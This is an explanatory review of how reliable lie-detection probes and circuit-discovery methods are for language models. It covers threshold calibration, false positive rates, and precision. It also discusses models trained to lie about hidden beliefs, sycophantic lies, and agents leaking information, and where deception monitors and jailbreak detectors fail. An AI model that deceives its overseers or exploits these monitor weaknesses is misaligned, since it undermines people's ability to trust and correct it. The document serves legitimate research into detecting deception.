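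The high AUROC is also weaker evidence of lie detection than it seems. Nearly all the lies were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers were not. A rule that checked only whether the reply denied knowing the answer had an AUROC of 0.916.

### A calibration error worth 23 percentage points

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the Goldowsky-Dill probe's reported recall, at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate, only by setting the threshold as the released code did, which differed from the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each response and sets the threshold on those averages. The code pooled the tokens from all the calibration responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the threshold set on averages, recall on a set of role-play scenarios fell to 73.2%.

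Surprisingly, correcting the threshold lowered recall. Individual tokens usually vary more than averages do, so one would expect the 99th percentile to be higher for tokens than for responses. The faulty threshold would then have been too strict, and correcting it would have raised recall. Cooney and colleagues do not explain the result, noting only that, according to the original researchers, small changes such as the choice of layer could greatly alter recall.

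Differences in response length could produce an error in this direction. For example, a calibration set might contain 980 responses of 200 tokens, in which no token scores above 1, and 20 responses of five tokens, in which every token scores 2. The short responses contribute only 0.05% of all tokens, so the pooled 99th percentile is at most 1. But they make up 2% of the responses, so the 99th percentile of the response averages is 2. The pooled threshold would flag all 20 short, honest responses, twice as many as intended. Nobody has shown that this happened, but comparing the scores of short and long calibration responses would test it.

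Whatever the cause, the faulty threshold must have been lower than the correct one, so the 96% came with a false positive rate above 1%. The correction doesn't change the probe's scores, so it doesn't affect the AUROC or the claim that the probe ranks deceptive responses above honest ones. But it refutes the claim that the probe catches nearly all deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate.

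*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in probes for AI agents under pressure to leak information. When the threshold was set so that about 5% of ordinary calls exceeded it, the probe caught most of the leaking calls during development. But an agent makes many calls per episode, and the probe also raised at least one alarm in a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak. With a stricter threshold, which about 5% of ordinary episodes exceeded, the probe caught about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak.

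### One per cent of which responses?

Even a correctly calculated threshold gives the intended false positive rate only on text that resembles the calibration set. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this on detectors that use a model's internals to identify jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions and applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model. Recalibrating on real prompts brought the rate closer to its target, but some types of attack then went mostly undetected, even where AUROC was high.

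Lie detectors have the same problem. Al Zami and colleagues compared six of them on Llama-3.3-70B, using five datasets from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers by language models. The six are a base probe of the kind described above, two "persona" detectors, a knowledge detector, and two detectors that are sums. The persona detectors use the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones, and the wider version adds ten characters who deny or admit what they know. The knowledge detector compares questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial.

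| Detector | AUROC | Lies caught, matched 1% | Lies caught, Alpaca 1% | Honest answers flagged, Alpaca 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider persona + knowledge | 0.906 | 38% | 47% | 7% |
| Wider persona | 0.899 | 47% | 41% | 3% |
| Persona + knowledge | 0.879 | 32% | 41% | 12% |
| Knowledge | 0.825 | 21% | 34% | 23% |
| Persona | 0.798 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Base probe | 0.778 | 32% | 28% | 3% |

For the "matched" column, the researchers set the threshold separately on each dataset so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers. The Alpaca threshold, with a nominal rate of 1%, flagged 3% to 23% of honest answers, depending on the dataset.

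The choice of calibration set also determines which detector looks best. The wider persona detector catches fewer lies than its combination with the knowledge detector at the Alpaca threshold, but more at the matched threshold. The combined detector's advantage at the Alpaca threshold comes with more than twice as many false positives, so a developer who compares only recall "at 1%" might choose the wrong detector.

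Al Zami and colleagues also report that moving from the Alpaca threshold to a matched one changed balanced accuracy by only 0.002 to 0.033 for the three detectors in that comparison. The choice between these thresholds therefore matters little to someone citing balanced accuracy, but it can greatly change the false alarm rate. By the formula above, the knowledge detector's balanced accuracy is about 0.60 at the matched threshold and 0.56 at the Alpaca threshold. Moving from the matched threshold to the Alpaca one raises the share of honest answers it flags from 1% to 23%, but the extra lies it catches offset most of the loss in balanced accuracy.

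### Do strict thresholds change the ranking?

AUROC counts performance at every false positive rate equally, including rates that no developer would tolerate. A detector with a higher AUROC can therefore catch fewer lies at a strict threshold. In the table, the knowledge detector has a higher AUROC than the base probe, but when both thresholds are set to a 1% false positive rate, it catches 21% of lies and the base probe catches 32%. The base probe also catches more at 5% and 10%, so its advantage isn't limited to one threshold. The wider persona detector catches the most lies at all three rates.

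Smaller differences between detectors are less reliable. One of the five datasets has only 100 honest answers, so its matched 1% threshold depends on one or two of them. The ranking also varies between models. The wider persona detector caught more lies than its combination with the knowledge detector on Gemma (43% against 30%), but fewer on Mistral (14% against 23%). On Qwen, no detector caught more than 3%. None of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any of the four models at this threshold, and that conclusion is more robust than any ranking of them.

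Comparing detectors at a fixed false positive rate doesn't always change their ranking. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares probes for harmful content, some trained on the model they monitor and others transferred from different models. The probes ranked in the same order by recall at a 10% false positive rate as by AUROC, but the gaps in recall were larger. On one dataset, recall was 82.0% for a probe trained on the model it monitored and 55.4% for a transferred one. However, 10% is a lenient rate, and a stricter one might have produced a different order.

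### What a flag means when lies are rare

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 1,000 are deceptive. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 responses. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = lies caught / (lies caught + false alarms)

| Recall | False positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision |
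|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1% | 960 | 9,990 | 8.8% |
| 73.2% | 1% | 732 | 9,990 | 6.8% |
| 73.2% | 3% | 732 | 29,970 | 2.4% |
| 73.2% | 0.1% | 732 | 999 | 42.3% |

The first two rows use the recall figures from before and after the calibration error. Precision hardly differs between them because most flagged responses are false alarms in both, but the number of missed lies rises from 40 to 268. The third row assumes that a nominal 1% false positive rate is really 3%, as it was for three of the detectors on Liars' Bench. The last row is optimistic, since a threshold strict enough to give a 0.1% rate would also lower recall. Checking such a threshold also takes a lot of data, because only one in 1,000 honest responses would exceed it.

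This arithmetic is familiar in computer security, where *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits it to Axelsson's work on intrusion detection. It also explains how a detector with a high AUROC can be of little practical use. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of cases were attacks, a threshold aimed at 80% recall gave a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. Precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if all were deliberately difficult. A precision figure should therefore come with both the assumed frequency of attacks and a description of the harmless cases.

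High precision is possible if the false positive rate is low enough. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that a defence that flagged only 0.1% of harmless cases would reach 47.4% precision when one case in 1,000 was an attack. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which may be little if a flag only prompts a second check.

The rarity of lies is less of a problem when an auditor wants to know whether a particular model lies unusually often. The auditor could ask it 1,000 questions and count how many answers the probe flags. If the probe's false positive rate on these questions were 1%, an honest model would produce about ten flags, so 30 would be strong evidence of a difference, even though nobody could say which flags were correct. But if these questions raised the false positive rate to 3%, an honest model would also produce about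 30. The auditor would therefore need to calibrate the threshold on similar questions put to a model known to be honest.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Researchers usually test deception probes on models prompted to lie, which may not resemble models that learned to lie in training. To compare the two, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One type of model assumed the user was female and translated into French accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief it denied.

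Three detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. The first, the Apollo probe, is the researchers' version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third uses the pattern in how strongly the model favours each answer to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The researchers set all three thresholds to flag 1% of Alpaca responses.

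| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Performance drops on both measures, so the threshold affects the size of the drop but not the main finding. The Apollo probe is almost useless on the trained models when judged by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC shows that its scores still contain some information.

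If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold and 0.54 at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. A better threshold might therefore raise the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to about 0.68, but not back to 0.85.

Much of the Did-You-Lie probe's advantage on the trained models may come from where its threshold happened to fall. Cooney and colleagues conclude that this probe retains the most signal of the three. It clearly does on balanced accuracy, but its median AUROC is the same as the Apollo probe's.

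When the researchers prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. The Apollo probe apparently fails on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. Training is the more likely cause of the Did-You-Lie probe's failures.

A fourth detector, another language model, performed better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. It read the reasoning and the response, then graded from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the response was a lie. It also had a cutoff, because only grades of 8 or more counted as lies, and the researchers chose that number without tuning it. Its success is partly due to the design of the test, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the written reasoning.

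Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible to use such detectors as part of a wider audit, where a moderate signal can help. They think the detectors are far from supporting confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it does not have a particular goal. That judgement holds under either measure, since even the AUROCs on the trained models are too low for such claims.

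### Choices that matter besides the threshold

A threshold can only use the information in a probe's scores, which depends largely on the training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts used as replies, the tokens included and the layer. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

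These figures don't show that instructions matter more than the threshold, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The figures also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. On Gemma, the researchers tried three layers but wrote 57 pairs of instructions, seven of which were controls about behaviour other than deception. If the sweep included those controls, part of the variance comes from probes that weren't meant to detect deception.

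Better instructions helped only modestly when a single probe had to cover all ten datasets, raising the average AUROC from 0.689 with the standard instructions to 0.721 with the best single alternative. Picking the best instructions for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect. Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training data from the same line of work and found that median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Scores for individual models changed by more than that in both directions, and one fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

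No threshold works well if a probe gives lies and honest answers almost the same scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found this problem with sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. The probes generally worked across these kinds, but their AUROC on sycophantic lies was only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the domains together did detect sycophantic lies, so the model's activations contained the information, and the earlier probes missed it because their training data was too narrow.

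Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how many layers a lie detector could read, how many examples it had and how large it was. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, while further layers added little. On types of lie absent from the training data, more layers did not always help, but a larger detector did. This study also measures success by AUROC, so it doesn't show how much access an auditor would need to reach a given recall at a strict threshold.

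### Role-play and misleading cues

A probe can separate lies from honest answers in a test by detecting a cue that merely accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cues using 8,916 responses from three models. Half were true answers the models gave as ordinary assistants, and the rest came from the same models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

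Most earlier probes separated true and false answers well, but they could have done so by recognising the prompt that assigned the character. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which the false answer had a feature that usually goes with truth. It was the more likely continuation of the text in the first, matched what a character privately believed in the second, and followed a formatting instruction that the true answer broke in the third. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the "model" answered either "(13)" or "[11]".

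The results below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. DolusChat is a large collection of paired honest and dishonest replies.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
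| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.328 means the probe scores an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about two times in three. Lowering the threshold would then tend to flag honest answers before lies. Reversing the probe's scores would help only if the auditor already knew the model was playing a character.

How serious this is for the older probes depends partly on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues compare each answer with what the ordinary assistant believes, so they count a model as lying when it plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat. A developer who wants to catch an intention to mislead might prefer a probe that ignores such role-play. The formatting test is harder to dismiss, because a monitor shouldn't give a correct sum in the wrong brackets a higher deception score than an incorrect sum in the right ones.

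The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed its training data to break the link between truth and such cues. They included questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly, and labelled the correct answer as true even though it disobeyed the instruction. The results with characters are better evidence, because the training data contained no characters and the probe's AUROC was still at least 0.900 on all three models.

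The new probe may still rely on untested cues. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three cue tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so something else must have misled it. The new probe's AUROCs also don't show how many lies it would catch at a threshold set on everyday responses.

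## Does a conclusion survive when all the choices vary at once?

Most of the experiments so far changed only one or two settings, but two analysts working separately would probably differ in several at once. Mahale varied seven choices together for one behaviour of GPT-2 small, and two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements about the model 73.2% of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with quite different edges did the same task about equally well, and concluded that the differences hardly mattered. These results conflict less than they seem to, because much of the disagreement Mahale found comes from differences in circuit size, and Bayat Makou and colleagues' result covers a narrower range of choices.

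### A method from psychology

When there is no real effect, a conventional significance test still finds one 5% of the time. An analyst who tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best one has a 64% chance of a false positive. *False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations and two experiments to show how easily undisclosed choices about collecting and analysing data produce significant results.

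*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed running every reasonable version of an analysis and reporting all the results. Each complete combination of choices is called a specification. Simonsohn and colleagues later introduced the specification curve, which sorts the results by size and shows underneath which choices produced each one. *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026) describes how Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the result depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

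Steegen and colleagues did not intend a multiverse analysis to produce a single summary number or a pass mark. Mahale's study has both.

### How Mahale measured disagreement

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation that includes a description of "the general logic of the AI system". A circuit could supply part of that description. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions.

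Mahale tested indirect object identification, using software that ranked edges with variants of edge attribution patching. Mahale varied the scoring objective, the type of ablation, the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selected the prompts. For each specification, the threshold either selected a circuit of 10 to 10,000 edges or rejected every edge. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

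A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of whether early, middle or late layers dominate and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale committed to this program before the main run, and did not use a language model for this step because its answers would have added more variation.

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications yield different statements:

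F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that yield statement c. Suppose three of five specifications yield "early" and two yield "late". The sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and N(N − 1) is 20, so F is 0.6. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since six of the ten possible pairs disagree.

The 7,561 circuits produced nine different statements, so the flip rate could be at most about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the circuits, and "late layers, sparse" accounted for another 28.5%. Pairs of circuits with one of each statement make up nearly a third of all flips. About a fifth of the flips are milder, because the two statements agree on the layers and differ only on size. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between the size classes were moved.

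Mahale also calculated the flip rate among pairs of specifications that share one setting:

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Scoring objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement, so a regulator who standardised only one would reduce it only a little. But the table doesn't rule out a large effect from the size threshold, because the 70.7% doesn't measure how often an analyst who changed only the threshold would reach a different statement. Suppose an analysis has two on-off settings, and the statement is "early" when they match and "late" when they differ. Two random specifications disagree about half the time, whether or not the first setting is fixed, yet changing only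 that setting always flips the statement.

### How much of the disagreement is circuit size?

Circuit size is a result of the seven choices. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Two circuits that differ this much will nearly always produce different statements, because the statement includes the size class. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

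The 27.1% averages results that differ greatly by circuit size. The table below compares the circuits with random sets of edges of the same size. It uses the full statement, which makes almost no difference once size is fixed (27.5% overall).

| Edges | Circuits | Flip rate | Flip rate, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20–200 | 1,449 | 34–58% | 64–73% |
| 500–2,000 | 928 | 43–57% | 0–14% |
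| 5,000–10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits of the same size disagree about 45% of the time below 5,000 edges and never above that. Mahale points out that 1,000 or more random edges touch all 156 components, so the program can give only one answer. Circuits of 5,000 edges probably reach the same limit, so their perfect agreement isn't evidence of a stable mechanism. These large circuits also seem to account for about 2,700 of the 3,107 cases of the most common statement, because no other statement about distributed circuits occurs often enough to include them. Most "early layers" results therefore come from settings that keep at least 15% of the model's edges.

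The smallest circuits answered about 51% of the prompts correctly on average, which is close to guessing if the choice is between two names. A third of the pool may therefore consist of circuits that can't do the task alone. These circuits still carry some information, since they disagree much less often than random sets of ten edges.

Mahale's best evidence comes from the circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges. At these sizes, random edges nearly always yield the same statement, while the discovered circuits yield different statements about half the time. So different settings must be concentrating the selected edges in different layers. But only 12% of the circuits are in this size range.

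Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap figures. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has a Jaccard overlap with it of only 0.1%. The median pair in this pool has an overlap of 4%, which Mahale describes as nearly disjoint, but given the circuits' sizes, the median would be just 5% even if the smaller circuit in every pair lay entirely inside the larger one. The mean is more informative, at 14% compared with 29% under full containment. The circuits do differ in their edges, but far less than the median suggests.

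The threshold rule rejected 52.3% of specifications, but this affects the overall flip rate less than the number suggests. Counting the rejected specifications as a tenth statement, "no circuit", would lower the flip rate from 73.2% to about 67%. Rejection rates also varied widely across metrics, as described earlier, and this matters more for the breakdown by metric.

### Did the analyses ask the same question?

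Some of the flips may be between correct answers to different questions. If late layers contain backups for an early component, that component may score well on sufficiency (what it achieves alone) but badly on comprehensiveness (the damage from removing it). An analyst measuring sufficiency could then correctly report early layers, while one measuring comprehensiveness could correctly report something else.

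*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) describes a similar problem in social science. In a pooled analysis of whether union members earn more, one estimate in five was negative. But some of the specifications estimated different quantities, depending on whether occupation influences union membership or results from it. Pooling them made a fairly consistent finding look fragile. Under each of six sets of causal assumptions that allowed an estimate, the wage premium was positive and statistically significant.

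Mahale's published counts allow a rough version of the same check. Two specifications with the same metric disagree 59.4% of the time, which implies that two with different metrics disagree about 81% of the time. Part of the flip rate may therefore arise because different metrics measure different things, but specifications often disagree even when they share a metric. However, about 77% of the same-metric pairs use comprehensiveness, because most circuits were rejected under the other metrics. The 59.4% therefore mostly reflects comprehensiveness, and it still combines circuits of very different sizes.

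Mahale could reply that the AI Act doesn't tell analysts which metric to use. A regulator who receives two incompatible descriptions has a problem even if neither analyst made a mistake. This is a good reason to report the pooled flip rate, as long as nobody takes it as a measure of how often circuit analyses are wrong.

The 73.2% flip rate gives every specification equal weight, but many analysts use the default settings, so it isn't the probability that two real analysts would disagree. If 80% of analysts used the same specification, two of them would both use it 64% of the time, and the flip rate could not exceed 36%. Their agreement wouldn't make the shared conclusion any more likely to be true. Linde and colleagues warn about a related "illusion of probability", the impression that the most common result in a multiverse is the one most likely to be correct. The 41.1% is a share of Mahale's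 grid and doesn't measure the chance that the behaviour is in the early layers.

The flip rate also depends on which specifications the researcher admits. Okubo describes a dispute over a political-science multiverse in which a critic's rules for which models were justified admitted only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications. The original researchers replied that what counts as justified is contested. Mahale's rule, which admits only settings from published implementations, is at least easy to check. But the software didn't include optimal ablation, another published method, so Mahale concludes that the measured flip rate is a lower bound. That doesn't follow, because adding a method whose circuits mostly led to the most common statement would lower the flip rate.

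It is unknown whether the result holds beyond one small model and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m with 924 discovery runs, but appears not to have published any results as of early December 2026.

### Different circuits, similar performance

For the 75 copying circuits described earlier, Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words in the prompts were. They used four levels of word frequency and a fifth condition that mixed words in their natural proportions.

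Circuits for words of different frequency had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from separate runs at the same frequency overlapped by only 0.013 to 0.032 more, so most of the structural difference would have appeared without any change in frequency.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one condition, such as rare words, and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the other four. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the edges came from and by an average of 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of the second figure to the first, called transfer efficiency, was 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point.

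| Model | Overlap between frequencies | Transfer efficiency | Circuit accuracy kept by edges in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

The edges that look specific to one frequency therefore help almost as much on the others. The researchers repeated the core tests on a grammar task, where the model must choose "is" or "are" despite a distracting noun, and transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Of the five models, only Pythia-410m showed a statistically reliable advantage for a circuit's own word frequency, of about two percentage points.

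The exact percentages depend on how activations are ablated. Those in the table come from replacing activations with values from an altered prompt. Replacing them with averages gave transfer efficiencies of 66% to 96%, but the advantage on a circuit's own condition was no longer statistically significant in any model. Replacing them with zeros was informative only in Pythia-160m, where transfer was nearly perfect. In the three larger models, the added edges improved accuracy by less than half a point on any condition, too little to compare.

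When the researchers checked neighbouring ACDC thresholds, transfer changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. However, they defined transfer differently for this check, as the mixed-word circuit's accuracy on the four frequency levels divided by its accuracy on mixed words. In the largest model, transfer was 93.5% with 2,097 edges and 88.0% with 1,197. This supports the general claim that the circuits work on other words, but the researchers did not recalculate the 81–97% at other thresholds.

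The sharing percentage affects another of their conclusions much more. At the strictest value, 100% (the last column of the table), the edges that pass in Pythia-1.4b keep only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. The core that recovered at least 99% in the larger models came from a looser rule, requiring an edge to appear in only three of the five conditions. An analyst who tried only the strict rule could have concluded that the circuits shared no adequate core.

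### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Bayat Makou and colleagues also examined what counts as keeping a circuit intact while ablating everything else. Suppose a head has edges to 50 later components, but the circuit includes only one of those edges. In edge-level evaluation, researchers keep that edge and ablate the other 49, whereas in source-level evaluation they keep all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

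The difference was largest for the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4b. Their accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. The same set of edges would pass a 90% cutoff at source level and fail almost any cutoff at edge level. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use the more lenient source-level evaluation.

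Source-level evaluation is acceptable if the claim is only that certain components are enough for the task. It is misleading when researchers use it to support a claim about particular connections, because most of the information may be travelling along edges that the algorithm discarded. It can also hide instability, because two circuits with few edges in common may include nearly the same components, in which case source-level evaluation tests nearly the same thing twice.

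### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Mahale rejects the explanation that many of the flips reflect which of several interchangeable circuits the algorithm happened to return, because the circuits do not get the same prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that their own circuits are interchangeable.

The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond chance:

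κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on an average of 60.3% of prompts. Given how often each was right, independent errors would have produced about 59.7%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

A kappa near zero is hard to interpret here. The smallest circuits perform close to chance, and two circuits that are guessing will have a kappa near zero whatever the model's mechanism is. Their low kappa is therefore no evidence against the view that circuits which do perform the task are interchangeable. The largest circuits averaged about 95% accuracy, so their kappa depends on a few errors. Two circuits could preserve the same mechanism but have a low kappa because they lost different minor edges and fail on different borderline examples.

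The copying circuits have low kappas as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, and cite this as support for their conclusion. But if the circuits' errors were independent, their average accuracies would produce agreement of about 79% to 93%. Their own kappas were near zero for circuits from the same word frequency and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different ones. Oddly, circuits from the more similar conditions agreed less. Circuits from the same frequency always come from separate runs with separate test prompts, so the way the researchers paired the prompts may have contributed. The two studies found similar results on individual prompts but drew opposite conclusions from them.

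The case for interchangeable circuits therefore rests on the transfer tests, which support a narrower claim than "the same computation". The tests rule out, at least for large effects, separate mechanisms for words of different frequency. In the small models trained on two separate rules, transfer efficiency between the rules' circuits was about −6%. But two circuits could both work on rare and common words while copying them by different methods.

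The contents of the circuits are better evidence of a shared method. In one known mechanism for copying text, an attention head records which word came before each position, and a later head looks up the match. Between 85% and 100% of the edges in this mechanism appeared in all five conditions.

Another experiment is less decisive. The researchers swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts with rare words and prompts with common ones, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time. But the swap worked best late in the network, where the model may already have computed the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had reached the two answers in different ways.

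Even finding the same circuit every time would not prove that a model has only one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods can merge different mechanisms into a single circuit when a dataset mixes examples that the model handles differently.

Several differences in design could explain why the two studies' results differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose thresholds that gave circuits with at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's rule also accepted circuits whose removal did damage, even if they couldn't do the task alone. The algorithms differed too. Mahale used edge rankings of a kind that did much worse than ACDC on the copying task. Computing time probably influenced the designs as well. The ACDC experiments took about 736 GPU-hours, which the researchers give as a reason for not trying more thresholds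 and runs.

Even if Mahale's working circuits were interchangeable, that would not justify a claim about which layers perform the task. If one circuit is mostly in early layers and an equally good one is mostly in late layers, the claim describes only the circuit that the settings selected. An engineer who monitored only those layers could miss the behaviour when the model produced it through the other circuit. The claim that a circuit is sufficient for the task is safer, because it can be true of both.

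## Can a cutoff be derived instead of picked?

Researchers have tried to derive cutoffs from agreement between settings, agreement between subsamples of the data, the noise in the scores, or the seriousness of different mistakes. Each method still requires the analyst to choose something, such as which settings have to agree or how much worse a missed lie is than a false alarm. Some of these choices are easier to defend than a convention like "the top 10%".

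### Keeping what survives every setting

Pruning an attribution graph requires two cutoffs, one share of influence for nodes and one for edges. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes the same graph under B different pairs of shares and gives each edge e a stability score:

s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

The consensus circuit consists of the edges with a score of 1, which is equivalent to applying a sharing percentage across settings instead of prompts, with P at 100%. Parekh treats edges with scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 as possible alternatives and those below 0.5 as noise. Pruning is fast, so the procedure adds only 5.5% to the time needed to compute the graph.

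The consensus across settings adds nothing to the strictest setting's result when each setting keeps every edge that the next stricter one keeps. Suppose a strict setting keeps the edges {a, b}, a moderate one keeps {a, b, c, d} and a lenient one keeps {a, b, c, d, e, f}. The edges common to all three are {a, b}, the same as the strict setting's result, and adding more lenient settings would not change that. If three settings instead keep {a, b, c}, {a, c, d} and {a, c, e}, the consensus is {a, c}, which none of them returned alone.

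Parekh's results confirm this. With node and edge shares of (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), the consensus equalled a single setting's result on all 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and all 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh therefore pairs every node share with every edge share, which gives nine settings. For example, (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but nearly all the edges between them, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps many nodes but fewer of their edges. With these nine settings, the consensus matched a single setting on only eight Gemma prompts and no Llama prompts.

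These counts may overstate how fully crossing solves the problem. An edge that survives both (0.6, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.95) has passed the stricter node share and the stricter edge share, so the consensus should be close to the result of the single setting (0.6, 0.95), though the two can differ somewhat because the algorithm applies the edge share after removing nodes. That setting is also the strictest of the three nested settings. On Gemma, it retained 81.7% of the graph's influence, compared with 82.2% for five crossed settings and 80.8% for nine. By this measure, an analyst would lose little by using that setting alone.

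The newer version of *CIRCUS*, from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that the consensus circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs and retains 86% of the influence. This size comparison is not very informative, because the union includes everything the most lenient settings keep, so any strict setting would produce a much smaller circuit. The ICML abstract also reports that the advantage holds on 94% of Gemma prompts and 95% of Llama prompts. In the earlier version, these percentages are the shares of prompts on which the consensus beat an equal number of edges ranked by influence. It beat randomly chosen edges on 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts, which is surprisingly few, since edges that survived every setting in a 25-setting run had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one.

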